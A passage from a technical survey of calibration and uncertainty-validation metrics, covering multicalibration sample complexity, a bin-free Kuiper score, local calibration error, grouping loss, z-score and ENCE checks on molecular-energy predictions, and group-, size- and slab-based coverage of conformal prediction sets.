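The first algorithms to reach ε⁻³ produced randomized predictors, which may give the same patient a different probability each time. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) achieves the same rate with a predictor that always gives the same patient the same probability. Its method must go through every group, which is impossible for a collection such as all small decision trees over a patient's features. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) instead uses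 a training procedure to search for badly calibrated groups. This method needs about d/ε³ cases, where d is the VC dimension of the collection. Earlier methods of this kind needed ε⁻⁷ or more.

These results are all about building a predictor. Okoroafor also considers how to estimate the error of a predictor that someone else built. If the predictor uses m distinct probabilities, about (d + m)/ε² cases are enough. For a fixed collection of groups and a model that uses only ten distinct probabilities, halving the tolerance ε therefore takes four times as much data, not eight.

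Computing the error can be harder than collecting the data. A group's predictions may be too high or too low at each stated probability, so m probabilities allow 2^m combinations of directions, or about a million for m = 20. Okoroafor proves that for some collections of groups, no efficient algorithm can approximate the error, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, although an efficient algorithm can learn a multicalibrated predictor for the same collections. If there are only a few thousand groups, a checker can easily compute each one's error directly. For collections too large to list, the checker can search for the worst group separately for each stated probability and direction. This takes only 2m searches, and the resulting error is never smaller than the ordinary one, but estimating it requires more data.

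The exponent rises further when a model predicts several linked quantities. In *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) find an exponent of k + 2 for k quantities, or 5 for a mean, a variance and a skewness. They also show why checking a predicted variance requires a predicted mean. Suppose two inputs are equally common, and the outcome is always 1 for one and always 2 for the other. The true variance is 0 for both, but a check that pools all cases with a predicted variance of 0 finds a variance of 1/4. If the model also predicts the mean, the check no longer pools the two inputs.

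### A score without bins

Guy and colleagues avoid bins by adding up the errors along the scale of stated probabilities. For each group, including the whole data set:

1. Sort the group's n cases by stated probability, lowest first.
2. Subtract each stated probability from its outcome (1 or 0), keep a running total that starts at zero, and divide it by n.
3. Take the highest point of the running total minus the lowest, counting the start. This is the Kuiper range D.
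4. Divide D by σ = √(Σ p(1 − p))/n, the standard deviation that the final total would have if the predictions were calibrated.

The score M is the largest D/σ over all groups, multiplied by the σ of the whole data set. The multiplication puts M on the same scale as the overall range and doesn't affect which group is worst.

The range D is the largest total error, in either direction, over any stretch of neighbouring stated probabilities. If predictions are too low at the bottom of the scale and too high at the top, the running total of errors rises and then falls back, and D equals the size of the rise.

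A small example has eight people in two groups. The table follows the calculation for group A.

| Stated probability | Event | Outcome minus probability | Running total | Divided by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | yes | +0.8 | 0.8 | 0.200 |
| 0.3 | yes | +0.7 | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| 0.7 | no | −0.7 | 0.8 | 0.200 |
| 0.8 | no | −0.8 | 0.0 | 0.000 |

The average prediction and the event rate are both 0.5, so the group passes a multiaccuracy check. But D is 0.375. The sum of p(1 − p) is 0.16 + 0.21 + 0.21 + 0.16 = 0.74, so σ is √0.74/4 = 0.215 and D/σ is 1.74.

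In group B, the stated probabilities are 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and the event happens in the last two cases. The running total falls to −0.5 before it returns to zero, so D is 0.125, σ is 0.203 and D/σ is 0.62. For all eight people together, D is 0.1875, σ is 0.148 and D/σ is 1.27. Group A has the largest D/σ, 1.74, so M is 1.74 × 0.148 = 0.26.

This doesn't show that the predictions for group A are miscalibrated, because perfectly calibrated predictions would give this group a range at least this large about 12% of the time. In large groups, D/σ averages about 1.6 by chance.

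Guy and colleagues applied the score to the earlier Orange County tablet-computer model and to a similar model for all of California, also based on census data (134,094 households). They also applied it to a model that predicted which of 80,796 people who received mailings from a veterans' charity the charity classed as "star donors". The data for that model came from the 1998 KDD Cup, a data-mining competition. The groups came from the same random splits as before. The table gives results for gradient-boosted decision trees on held-out data, before and after recalibration with isotonic regression. The last column is the largest D over the groups, not divided by σ.

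| Data | Range D for all cases | Score M | Largest D, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange County | 0.041 → 0.014 | 0.072 → 0.039 | 0.42 → 0.38 |
| California | 0.057 → 0.004 | 0.057 → 0.017 | 0.41 → 0.53 |
| KDD Cup | 0.089 → 0.007 | 0.090 → 0.015 | 0.39 → 0.42 |

After recalibration, the overall range for both census data sets was slightly below its chance average, so an overall check would not detect a problem. But the worst group still had a D/σ of about 6 in California and about 4.5 in Orange County. With 1,000 groups, the Bonferroni-corrected 5% threshold is about 4.4, at least for groups large enough for the normal approximation, so the California result is strong evidence of a remaining failure, while the Orange County result is borderline.

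Without the division by σ, the score barely responds to large improvements. Recalibration reduced the overall range by a factor of 15 in the California data and 14 in the KDD Cup data, yet the unweighted maximum rose in both. Guy and colleagues tested 72 combinations of data, model and recalibration method, and in most the unweighted maximum was at most a few times what chance would produce in the group where it occurred. They call it "completely useless" because it mostly picks out the noisiest small groups.

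Dividing by σ weights groups roughly by the square root of their size, a compromise between weighting by size and normalizing. In a data set of 10,000, a group of 100 whose predictions are all 40 points too low contributes about 0.04 to M, compared with 0.4 if normalized and 0.004 if weighted by size. A 5-point error across the whole data set would outrank it. Guy and colleagues see this as an advantage, since people usually fix gross errors first. Anyone responsible for the small group, however, has reason to look at D/σ for every group, not only at the maximum.

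The range also misses some patterns that bins can detect. If the predictions are 10 points too low and 10 points too high in alternate tenths of the scale, the running total keeps returning to zero and D is only about 0.01, while the ECE with ten matching bins is 0.1. This pattern is unlikely for a smooth model, but it may occur after recalibration with a step function.

### Comparing each case with similar ones

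Local calibration error replaces named groups with a neighbourhood around each case. Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2021), in *Local Calibration*, use a kernel, a function that gives each pair of inputs a similarity between 0 and 1. For a case x, the score is

LCE(x) = | Σ k(x, xᵢ)(pᵢ − cᵢ) | / Σ k(x, xᵢ),

where pᵢ is the model's confidence in its top class and cᵢ is 1 if that class was correct. Both sums run over the cases in the same confidence bin as x. Suppose a bin has three cases with confidence 0.8. The model was right about x and wrong about the other two, whose similarities to x are 0.5 and 0.1. Then LCE(x) is (−0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8)/1.6 = 0.175.

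A bandwidth γ controls how fast similarity falls with distance. If γ is very large, every case in the bin counts equally and the score is the bin's ordinary calibration error. If γ is very small, each case is compared only with itself, so the largest LCE approaches 1 on any big data set because at least one confident prediction will be wrong. Luo and colleagues plot the largest LCE against γ and choose a value between these extremes.

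In their theory, a single isolated input can greatly increase the number of cases that guarantees a given accuracy everywhere. That number grows with the inverse fourth power of the smallest average similarity between any input and the rest of its bin, so halving that similarity multiplies the number by 16.

Distances between raw images mean little, so the kernel compares representations. Luo and colleagues took theirs from Inception-v3, a separate image network, and reduced its 2,048 features either to two or three with t-SNE or to 50 with principal component analysis. A suitable bandwidth was 0.2 for three t-SNE features and 0.4 for the 50 components. For tabular data they used the last hidden layer of the model under test, which has the weakness described earlier that inputs the model confuses lie close together. The score depends on the representation and bandwidth, so comparing two models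 requires using the same ones for both.

For a standard image classifier on ImageNet, the best-calibrated confidence bin had an ordinary error of 0.0061 but an average LCE of 0.0411. Luo and colleagues conclude that overconfident and underconfident predictions cluster in different regions of the bin. Some of the difference is probably noise, since the LCE averages absolute values, so random errors don't cancel out. If each neighbourhood were equivalent to 100 independent cases and the model were right 90% of the time, perfect calibration would still give an average of about 0.024. The simulation described earlier would show how much of the 0.0411 is due to miscalibration rather than noise.

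Luo and colleagues provide better evidence that the neighbourhoods are meaningful. When they reset each confidence to the weighted accuracy of its neighbourhood, the worst errors in sensitive groups such as racial groups fell, although the method didn't use group labels. appliedAI's *Local calibration* (2022) notes that overall calibration got somewhat worse.

The original score considers only the top class. A model that grades cells by cancer stage could be well calibrated on its top class and still give poor probabilities for a rare intermediate stage. Barbera, Perini and colleagues (2025), in *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance*, extend the score to all classes. They take the difference between the vector of predicted probabilities and the true class, coded as a 1 and zeros. They then average these differences over the neighbourhood, add up the absolute values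 and divide by the number of classes. The absolute values can't add up to more than 2, so with 100 classes the general formula can't exceed 0.02. Scores for tasks with different numbers of classes therefore aren't comparable.

They also bound the score by the sum of three terms: the true local error, a noise term that grows as the kernel concentrates on fewer neighbours, and a bias term that grows as it includes more distant ones. They prove that, with enough data, a high binned error implies poor local calibration, but a low one doesn't rule it out, because errors can cancel within bins.

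Their experiments show that the choice of score can change which method looks best. On the image set CIFAR-10, their recalibration network had the lowest local error, at 0.0079 against 0.0086 for the runner-up. But its ordinary ECE was 0.0048, worse than the 0.0037 of Dirichlet calibration, an older method. Their network also learns a new representation that moves similar images closer together. A method that does this could lower its local error just by rearranging the neighbours, so a fair comparison needs a representation that none of the methods has changed.

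### Grouping loss

Under the Brier score, the grouping loss introduced earlier is a variance of true probabilities, which nobody observes directly. In 2022, Perez-Lebel and colleagues gave the first practical way to estimate part of this loss.

Suppose a model gives many inputs a score of 0.7, and the event happens in 70% of them. The checker divides these inputs into two regions of equal size and finds event rates of 0.6 and 0.8. The variance of these rates is 0.01, so the grouping loss at this score is at least 0.01. If the model were multicalibrated across these regions, the event rate would be 0.7 in both and the bound would be zero.

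The true loss may be much larger, because the probabilities can also vary within each region. In the extreme case, every outcome is certain in advance and the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If inputs never repeat, no data set can distinguish this case from one where the probability is constant within each region, for the same reason that nobody can verify coverage at every input. Finer regions may raise the lower bound, but no partition can rule out further variation within its regions. A low value is therefore only weak reassurance, although a high value is still a reason to reject a model.

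The estimate needs some care. Perez-Lebel and colleagues grow a decision tree within each score bin on half the data, to find regions with different event rates, and measure the rates on the other half. They then make two corrections:

- Sampling noise makes the regions look more different than they are. Two regions of 30 cases, both with a true rate of 0.7, show a variance of 0.0035 on average, a third of the value in the example. The estimator subtracts the expected noise.
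- Each bin contains a range of scores, so the true probabilities in it vary even if there is no grouping loss. For calibrated scores spread evenly over a bin, this adds about 0.0004 when the bin is a fifteenth of the scale wide, but 0.02 when it covers half the scale. The estimator subtracts this as well.

They applied the method to 15 image classifiers. Most had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of familiar objects. ConvNeXt Tiny was well calibrated after isotonic regression but strongly overconfident in one part of the feature space and underconfident in the other. Recalibrating the scores didn't help, because inputs that share a score all get the same new score. A language model that sorted questions by topic had the same problem on topics it had not seen in training, but showed no sign of it on familiar ones.

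They found little or no grouping loss on the ordinary ImageNet validation images. Luo and colleagues did find local errors on the same kind of data, but an error of 0.04 is only 0.0016 when squared, and part of it was probably noise. Both results are consistent with small local errors on familiar images and larger ones on unfamiliar images.

Later work examines when grouping loss affects decisions. Suppose a doctor treats everyone whose predicted risk is above a threshold t, and a group of patients share a score for which the true event rate is c, above t. If all their true risks lie between t and 1, treating them all is right, and the variance of their risks is at most (1 − c)(c − t). *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) proves that any grouping loss above this limit must cause some wrong decisions, and gives a lower bound on the harm they do. With c = 0.7 and t = 0.5, the limit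 is 0.06, so a grouping loss of 0.01 doesn't have to cause any wrong decisions. In the cancer example, c is 0.6 and the grouping loss is 0.16, far above the limit of 0.04 at the same threshold. The doctor would wrongly treat half of those patients, whose risk is only 0.2.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) adds another term, for differences that the inputs don't capture. For example, two patients with identical records may have different risks because of a gene that nobody tested. The "true probability" in the grouping loss is an average over such patients, so a model with no grouping loss can still be wrong about both, and only new measurements could distinguish them.

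## Checking forecasts given as a mean and a standard deviation

When a forecast consists of a mean m and a standard deviation u, the checks assume that the error is the reported uncertainty times a random number, y − m = u·ε, where ε has mean 0 and variance 1. Then z = (y − m)/u equals ε, so z² should average 1. This holds whatever the shape of ε's distribution, so the errors need not be normal.

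If the outcome is a measurement with some uncertainty, Pernot combines that with the prediction uncertainty, so a prediction uncertainty of 4 and a measurement uncertainty of 3 give u = √(16 + 9) = 5. If m and u come from a small ensemble of n predictions, u is a noisy estimate, which raises the target for the variance of z. For normal errors, the target is about (n − 1)/(n − 3), which is 1.07 for 30 members but 2 for five.

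### Why z-scores are the stricter check

Comparing the mean squared error with the mean of u² can't detect uncertainties attached to the wrong cases, as the earlier shuffling simulation showed. Suppose the true standard deviation is 1 for half the cases and 3 for the other half, and the model reports them the wrong way round. The mean squared error and the mean of u² are both 5, so the forecasts look perfectly calibrated. But the mean of z² is (1/9 + 9)/2 ≈ 4.6, when it should be 1.

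If the reported uncertainties are unrelated to the errors, the mean of z² is the mean squared error times the mean of 1/u². Unless u is constant, the mean of 1/u² is larger than 1 divided by the mean of u². Uncertainties in random order therefore give a mean z² above 1 whenever they pass the cruder comparison. The z-score check isn't always stricter, though, since the earlier example of randomly varying uncertainties passed it and failed the cruder comparison.

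Neither check separates bias from spread. If a model always predicts 3 units too low and reports u = 5, and the outcomes have a standard deviation of 4, the mean of z² is (9 + 16)/25 = 1. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) objects that a model can compensate for errors in its mean by enlarging its variance. The mean of z reveals the bias here, because it is 0.6 instead of 0, but it would be 0 if half the predictions were 3 too low and the other half 3 too high, all with u = 5. The paper therefore proposes a stronger condition, in which both the mean and the variance must be right among cases that share the same predicted mean and variance.

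### The local analysis

In symbols, consistency requires E[z² | u] = 1 at every u, and adaptivity requires E[z² | x] = 1 at every x. Pernot tests both with the same procedure:

1. Compute z for every case, and check the means of z and z² over the whole data set. Bins contain fewer cases, so they are worse at detecting an error that affects all cases equally.
2. Sort the cases by the conditioning variable and cut them into bins of at least 100.
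3. Compute the means of z and z² in each bin.
4. Attach a 95% confidence interval to each. The textbook formula with Student's t-distribution works for the mean of z. The mean of z² needs a bootstrap, with 1,500 resamples or so.
5. Count the share of bins whose interval for the mean of z² contains 1. If the forecasts are calibrated, this share of valid bins should be about 95%. It needs a confidence interval too, because the number of bins is limited.
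6. Plot the bins in order and look for neighbours that fail in the same direction.

The last step checks whether the failed bins are clustered, which the share of valid bins doesn't show. With 100 bins, about five fail by chance, but they should be scattered. The probability that three particular neighbours all fail on the low side is 0.025³, or about 1 in 64,000, so even a short run is strong evidence of a local problem. When the plot is too crowded to read, Pernot uses the autocorrelation function, which gives the correlation between the values of bins one, two, three or more places apart. If the correlation declines slowly with distance, the failures form a trend.

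The bootstrap intervals are somewhat too narrow. Pernot found that with 100 cases per bin, nominal 95% intervals contain the true value at least 90% of the time. Perfectly calibrated forecasts may therefore fail in up to ten bins out of 100 instead of five, so a 0.90 share of passing bins is weak evidence of miscalibration.

A bin can also count as valid even when the uncertainties in it are moderately wrong. With 100 cases and normal errors, the mean of z² has a standard error of √(2/100) = 0.14, so the interval extends about 0.28 to either side. Uncertainties that are 10% too small raise the mean of z² to only 1.23, so most bins would pass. The share of valid bins depends on bin size as well as forecast quality, so it can't be used to rank models tested with different bin sizes.

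### The molecular energies

The 13,885 molecular energies mentioned earlier are the fullest worked example. Busk and colleagues developed a neural network that predicted the energy needed to break each molecule into atoms, and recalibrated its uncertainties with isotonic regression. Over all molecules, the mean of z² is 0.96 ± 0.02, and the mean of z is 0.008, which is indistinguishable from zero. The table compares Pernot's shares of valid bins for the mean of z², reported earlier, with those for the mean of z. Heteroatoms are atoms other than carbon and hydrogen.

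| Sorted by | Valid for the mean of z | Valid for the mean of z² |
|---|---|---|
| Reported uncertainty | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Molecular mass | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Fraction of heteroatoms | 0.80 | 0.62 |

Pernot calls the consistency imperfect but free of strong local failures. With 100 bins, the 95% interval for a share of 0.86 runs from about 0.78 to 0.92. This interval includes 0.90 but not 0.95, so whether consistency passes depends on how far the bootstrap intervals fall short of their stated coverage. The result for adaptivity is much clearer, because shares of 0.60 and 0.62 are far below both values.

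The plots show that the mean of z² is around 0.5 for many molecules lighter than 120 daltons. If bias there is negligible, the typical error is √0.5 = 0.71 times the reported uncertainty, so the uncertainties are too large by the factor of 1.4 (1/0.71) given earlier. An uncertainty reported as 0.014 electronvolts should have been 0.010. For molecules heavier than about 130 daltons, the uncertainties are slightly too small. The overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in the overall figure of 0.96.

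The uncertainties are also too large for molecules in which fewer than a tenth of the atoms are heteroatoms. As the fraction of heteroatoms increases, the mean of z drifts from positive to negative, so the network predicts slightly too low for molecules with few heteroatoms and slightly too high for those with many. The overall mean of z is close to zero, so it does not show this trend either.

One remedy is to rescale the uncertainties separately for light and heavy molecules. The review *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) suggests that the scaling factor may have to vary with the input. Pernot (2023), in *Can bin-wise scaling improve consistency and adaptivity of prediction uncertainty*, tried this on the same network's original uncertainties, before isotonic regression. These uncertainties were much too large, with a mean z² of 0.32 on the test molecules.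 Pernot divided a separate set of 10,000 molecules into bins, found the factor that brought the mean z² to 1 in each bin, and applied these factors to the test molecules.

With 80 bins along molecular mass, the 95% interval for the share of valid bins for mass was 0.87 to 0.98 on the molecules used to fit the factors, but 0.52 to 0.71 on the test molecules, the same as for isotonic regression. Pernot also tried a grid of 20 uncertainty bins by 20 mass bins. This did slightly better for mass, at 0.61 to 0.79, but it put the overall mean of z² off by a factor of about 1.2. Each of the 400 factors came from about 25 molecules, so many of them probably fitted noise. Both methods would have passed a check on the molecules used for fitting, so the local analysis needs data that played no part in the recalibration.

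### Relative calibration error and ENCE

Many studies summarize the bins with the expected normalized calibration error (ENCE), which Levi and colleagues introduced. It starts from the relative calibration error of a bin:

RCE = (RMV − RMSE)/RMV,

where RMV is the square root of the mean of u² in the bin and RMSE is the square root of its mean squared error. If the reported uncertainty in a bin is 2.0 and the typical error is 1.5, the relative calibration error is 0.25. ENCE is the average of its absolute value over the bins.

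Studies usually bin by reported uncertainty, so their ENCE measures consistency. Binning by an input feature makes it measure adaptivity instead. Plotting the signed error of each bin gives a local analysis much like the one for z-scores, and Pernot suggests this for people who already use software that computes ENCE. However, like the cruder overall check, the relative error ignores which uncertainty belongs to which case within a bin. This hardly matters when the uncertainties in a bin are similar, but molecules with similar masses can have very different uncertainties. The mean of z² is therefore the better choice for measuring adaptivity.

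ENCE also penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. Uncertainties ten times too large give a relative error of 0.9, while uncertainties ten times too small give −9, so one badly overconfident bin can dominate the average. *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values* (Pernot, 2024) instead averages the absolute value of the logarithm of each bin's mean z², so means of 2 and 0.5 both contribute 0.69.

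Studies also use the name ENCE for different formulas. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) compares the squares, which changes the 0.25 in the example to 0.44. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026), which deals with optical pulse sensors, describes a weighted average over bins. Two published ENCE values may therefore not be comparable even if both use 15 bins.

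The number of bins matters because of the noise floor. In a bin of k cases with normal errors and a correct, nearly constant u, the RMSE varies around u with a relative standard deviation of about 1/√(2k). The average absolute deviation is √(2/π) times that, or 1/√(πk). With M cases in N equal bins, k is M/N, so perfectly calibrated forecasts have an expected ENCE of about

0.56 × √(N/M).

Pernot's simulations give the same coefficient. When ε follows a heavier-tailed Student's t-distribution with six degrees of freedom, the expected value rises to about 0.004 + 0.78 × √(N/M). The table shows the results of both formulas for 10,000 perfectly calibrated forecasts.

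| Bins | Normal errors | Student's t, 6 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.029 |
| 50 | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| 100 | 0.056 | 0.082 |

An ENCE of 0.05 from 50 bins is therefore higher than expected from perfect forecasts if the errors are normal, but lower if they have the heavier tails. Someone who doesn't know the shape of the error distribution can't tell which case applies, so no ENCE value can serve as a general pass mark. Pernot found that the z-scores were clearly not normal in seven or eight of nine published data sets on molecules and materials.

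Pernot advises simulating the expected score under at least two error distributions and using it for a verdict only if the results agree. The checker then compares the expected score with a bootstrap interval for the observed score. In one set of 2,040 materials predictions, the ENCE with 20 bins was 0.097, with an interval of 0.074 to 0.101. The expected value was 0.058 for normal errors, which means failure, and 0.083 for the heavier-tailed errors, which means a pass. The z-scores in this set were close to normal, so failure was the more plausible verdict.

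The extrapolation method described earlier needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. When Pernot applied it to the logarithmic score, all nine data sets failed the consistency test, including the molecular energies. Pernot also suggests using the share of valid bins, but says its reliability still needs testing on a wider range of data.

Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, compared calibration metrics on 26 data sets and named ENCE one of the two most dependable. This seems to be the opposite conclusion about ENCE, but they mainly asked whether metrics can be used to rank forecasts sensibly, for example before and after recalibration, rather than whether a particular set of forecasts is calibrated. ENCE can be used for ranking if the data and bins stay the same, and Pernot accepts it for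 such comparisons. Wibbeke and colleagues also bin only by reported uncertainty, so their result doesn't concern adaptivity. They warn that metrics often contradict each other, which lets people pick a flattering one. This is a good reason to choose the score before seeing the results.

### Checking whether larger uncertainties go with larger errors

Some studies report the rank correlation between the reported uncertainties and the sizes of the errors. Doubling every uncertainty leaves this correlation unchanged, so it can't show calibration. It also shouldn't be close to 1, because a case with a large uncertainty can still have a small error by chance. In Pernot's nine data sets, perfectly calibrated normal forecasts with the same uncertainties would have had correlations between 0.11 and 0.57. A higher correlation may only mean that the uncertainties vary more.

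A confidence curve is more informative. The checker removes the cases with the largest uncertainties, a few at a time, and plots the RMSE of those that remain. The curve should fall steadily. If the forecasts are consistent, the expected mean squared error of the remaining cases equals their mean squared uncertainty, whatever the shape of the error distribution. Pernot therefore considers the confidence curve the only check in the study for which a simulated reference works well even when that shape is unknown.

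### Heavy tails

Every statistic so far is an average of squares, so a few extreme cases can determine the result. If z follows a t-distribution with four or fewer degrees of freedom, z² has infinite variance and its mean has no finite standard error. The t-distribution that best fits the molecular energies has about four degrees of freedom.

*Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (Pernot, 2024) tested how heavy tails affect the mean of z² and the relative calibration error. Each simulation generated 1,000 calibrated data sets of 5,000 cases and counted how often each statistic's 95% bootstrap interval contained its target value. When only the uncertainties had heavy tails, this rate stayed at 95% for the mean of z² but fell below 80% for the relative calibration error in the most extreme case. When ε had heavy tails, both statistics became unreliable below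 six degrees of freedom, and the rate fell to about 65% at 2.1 degrees. The bootstrap intervals were too narrow because most samples contain too few of the rare large errors.

The two statistics disagreed about average calibration on five of the nine real data sets, including the molecular energies. For that set, the mean of z² was 0.97 and passed, because its interval of 0.94 to 1.01 included 1. The relative calibration error was −0.26, as if typical errors were 26% larger than the reported uncertainties, but it only just failed, because its interval of −0.68 to −0.001 barely excluded 0. A small fraction of very large uncertainties caused most of the disagreement. A large uncertainty makes z small, so it has little influence on the mean of z², but it can greatly change the mean of u². After Pernot removed the 5% of cases with the largest uncertainties, the two statistics agreed much better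 on this set and two others. In the remaining two sets, the errors also had heavy tails, and Pernot considers neither statistic trustworthy for them.

Pernot recommends screening the data with a robust measure of skewness, the difference between the mean and the median divided by the average distance from the median. It lies between −1 and 1, and is about 0.64 for the square of a normal variable. The relative calibration error is suspect if the skewness of u² exceeds 0.6 or that of the squared errors exceeds 0.8, and the mean of z² is suspect if the skewness of z² exceeds 0.8. These limits come from simulations that imitate chemistry and materials data, so they are only a rough guide elsewhere. For the molecular energies, the skewness is 0.93 for u² and 0.78 for z², which rules out the relative calibration error and leaves the mean of z² just within its limit.

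A later collection of 33 materials data sets showed the same problem. Jacobs and colleagues had recalibrated the uncertainties with a method that pushes the mean of z² towards 1, yet the two statistics agreed on only 14 of the sets. In one set of 5,905 cases, five outlying errors raised the mean of z² to about 820, but the bootstrap interval was so wide that the set still passed. A pass should therefore be reported with its interval, as with small groups.

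Binning by uncertainty groups similar uncertainties together, which removes most of the problem with u², but each bin can still contain extreme errors. ENCE, the local z-score analysis, and recalibration methods that use the same averages all have this weakness. Pernot describes three options: retraining the model with the worst cases added until the tails shrink, giving up formal tests and judging calibration from plots, or replacing standard deviations with prediction intervals or distributions. Pernot considers the last option the most promising.

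### Counting outcomes within 1.96 standard deviations

The same mean and standard deviation can be used to check intervals. Pernot (2024), in *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty*, counts how often |z| is at most 1.96, which should be 95% of the time. This percentage is exact for normal errors and nearly right for much heavier tails. If z follows a t-distribution with more than three degrees of freedom, scaled to variance 1, the coverage stays within half a percentage point of 95%.

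The choice of 95% is essential. With four degrees of freedom, the interval m ± 1.96u contains 95.0% of outcomes, but m ± u contains 77% instead of the 68% expected for normal errors. Someone who checked only the narrower interval would conclude that correct uncertainties were too large. In all 33 materials data sets, the one-standard-deviation intervals covered too many outcomes.

The new check raises the skewness limit for z² from 0.8 to 0.85, which reduces the number of untestable sets from 16 to 10. Of the 23 testable sets, 18 passed and 5 failed because they covered slightly too many outcomes (at most 97%). The count and the mean of z² agreed on 13 of the 17 sets that both could test.

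Pernot then divided each of the 18 passing sets into 20 bins by reported uncertainty. Few bins failed, which supports consistency, although the worst set had four failures and its uncertainties between 0.2 and 0.3 were consistently too small. Pernot didn't sort these sets by input features, so their adaptivity remains untested.

Testing coverage has less power than testing the mean of z² when the errors are close to normal. If the errors are normal and the uncertainties are 20% too large, the mean of z² is 0.69, and a two-sided test at the 5% level needs about 140 cases to detect this with 80% power. Coverage rises from 95% to 98.1%, which takes about 300 cases to detect. It seems best to use the mean of z² when the skewness is clearly below the limit, and coverage when it is close to the limit or above it.

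Coverage also doesn't measure how large a miss is. The five errors that raised the mean of z² to 820 could change the coverage of their 5,905 cases by less than 0.1 percentage points. Cases with errors this large may be data-entry mistakes or the most dangerous predictions in the set, so anyone who relies on coverage should also check the largest z-scores individually.

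## Checking the coverage of intervals and sets by group, slice and size

In each test case, the interval or set either contains the outcome (a hit) or doesn't (a miss). The common scores differ mainly in how they group these hits and misses. Some use named groups, some use the size of the set, and one uses the worst slice found by searching the input space.

### Gaps between named groups

Let c_g be the coverage in group g, n_g the number of cases in it, n the total number of cases and G the number of groups. With a target of 1 − α, three scores summarize the groups:

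- Coverage gap: (1/G) Σ |c_g − (1 − α)|
- Weighted coverage gap: Σ (n_g/n) |c_g − (1 − α)|
- Feature-stratified coverage: the smallest c_g

The table shows 90% intervals in three groups.

| Group | Cases | Hits | Coverage | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 736 | 92% | 0.02 |
| B | 150 | 126 | 84% | 0.06 |
| C | 50 | 38 | 76% | 0.14 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 0 |

The coverage gap is 0.073, the weighted gap is 0.032 and the feature-stratified coverage is 76%.

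The plain gap weights group C as heavily as group A, which is 16 times larger, so it is more sensitive to noise in small groups. The weighted gap is easier to interpret because Braun and colleagues show that it estimates the average distance between the coverage at an input and the target, provided that coverage changes smoothly and the groups become finer as the data grow. With broad groups, overcoverage and undercoverage within a group still cancel. Both gaps also count overcoverage the same as undercoverage. In the example, half of the weighted gap comes from group A, whose intervals are only slightly too wide.

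Feature-stratified coverage has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't detect overcoverage. Like the one-sided tests described earlier, it needs to be reported with a measure of width. It also doesn't show how many cases are affected, and the minimum over many small groups is low by chance.

An ordinary conformal method can produce large differences in coverage between groups. *Knowing what you know* (Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi, 2020) simulates one easy class with 70% of the cases and three easily confused classes with 10% each. The standard 90% sets covered nearly all outcomes for 70% of the cases, typically those in the easy class, which leaves coverage of about 67% for the rest.

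### Grouping by the size of the set

Size-stratified coverage is also the lowest coverage in any group, but the sets are grouped by size. A set's size indicates its uncertainty, so this metric checks whether coverage is consistent across levels of uncertainty. The grouping requires no features, which makes it convenient for images.

Angelopoulos and Bates suggest three bins for a classifier: sets with one class, two classes, and more than two. If 600 sets have one class and 95% coverage, 300 have two and 85%, and 100 have more than two and 75%, overall coverage is 90% but size-stratified coverage is 75%, the lowest of the three. A variant called size-stratified coverage violation (SSCV) takes the largest gap, in either direction, between a bin's coverage and the target, which is 0.15 here for a 90% target. SSCV would be zero under exact conditional coverage (*Evidential Uncertainty Sets in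 Deep Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction*, 2024).

Cauchois and colleagues found both overcoverage and undercoverage on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The standard conformal method covered too many outcomes when its sets were small. One method designed for better conditional coverage covered too few outcomes with small sets and too many with large ones. Their own method had nearly the same coverage at most set sizes, but about 2% of its sets contained all 1,000 classes and so always included the correct one.

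### Dependence between coverage and length

Feldman and colleagues avoid size bins by measuring how strongly coverage depends on interval length. Let L be the length and let V be 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. Their first score is the absolute Pearson correlation,

|Cov(L, V)| / √(Var(L) Var(V)).

If the length L depends only on the input and coverage is the same at every input, L and V are independent, so their correlation is zero.

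But correlation detects only a straight-line trend. If lengths of 1, 2 and 3 are equally common and have coverage of 85%, 100% and 85%, the correlation is zero even though coverage depends on length. The second score, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), can detect this dependence. It measures whether pairs of cases with similar lengths are both hits or both misses more often than expected by chance. Because V has only two values, this amounts to comparing the whole distribution of lengths among the hits with that among the misses. In the example, 37% of the hits have length 2 but none of the misses do. With a suitable measure of similarity and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only when L and V are independent.

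Independence between interval length and coverage does not guarantee conditional coverage, though. Suppose two groups get intervals of the same lengths, but coverage is 98% in one and 82% in the other at every length. The chance of a hit then doesn't depend on length, so both scores are zero. Neither formula includes the target coverage, so intervals that cover only 80% of outcomes at every input also score zero.

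All size-based scores fail when every set has the same size. Size-stratified coverage then has a single bin and equals the overall coverage. HSIC is zero because hits and misses have identical lengths, and the correlation is undefined because Var(L) is zero, though software may report it as 0.

This is common because the simplest conformal method for numerical outcomes scores each held-out case by its absolute error, and so adds the same margin to every prediction. In the earlier example, the reported uncertainty was constant, so no size-based score could have detected the failure.

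### Searching for the worst slab

Worst-slab coverage, which Cauchois and colleagues introduced, searches the inputs themselves. A slab is the region between two parallel planes, {x : a ≤ v·x ≤ b}, where v is a direction in the input space. If v points along age, a slab is an age range. An oblique direction gives a range of some weighted sum of the features. The score is

WSC = the lowest coverage in any slab that contains at least a share δ of the cases.

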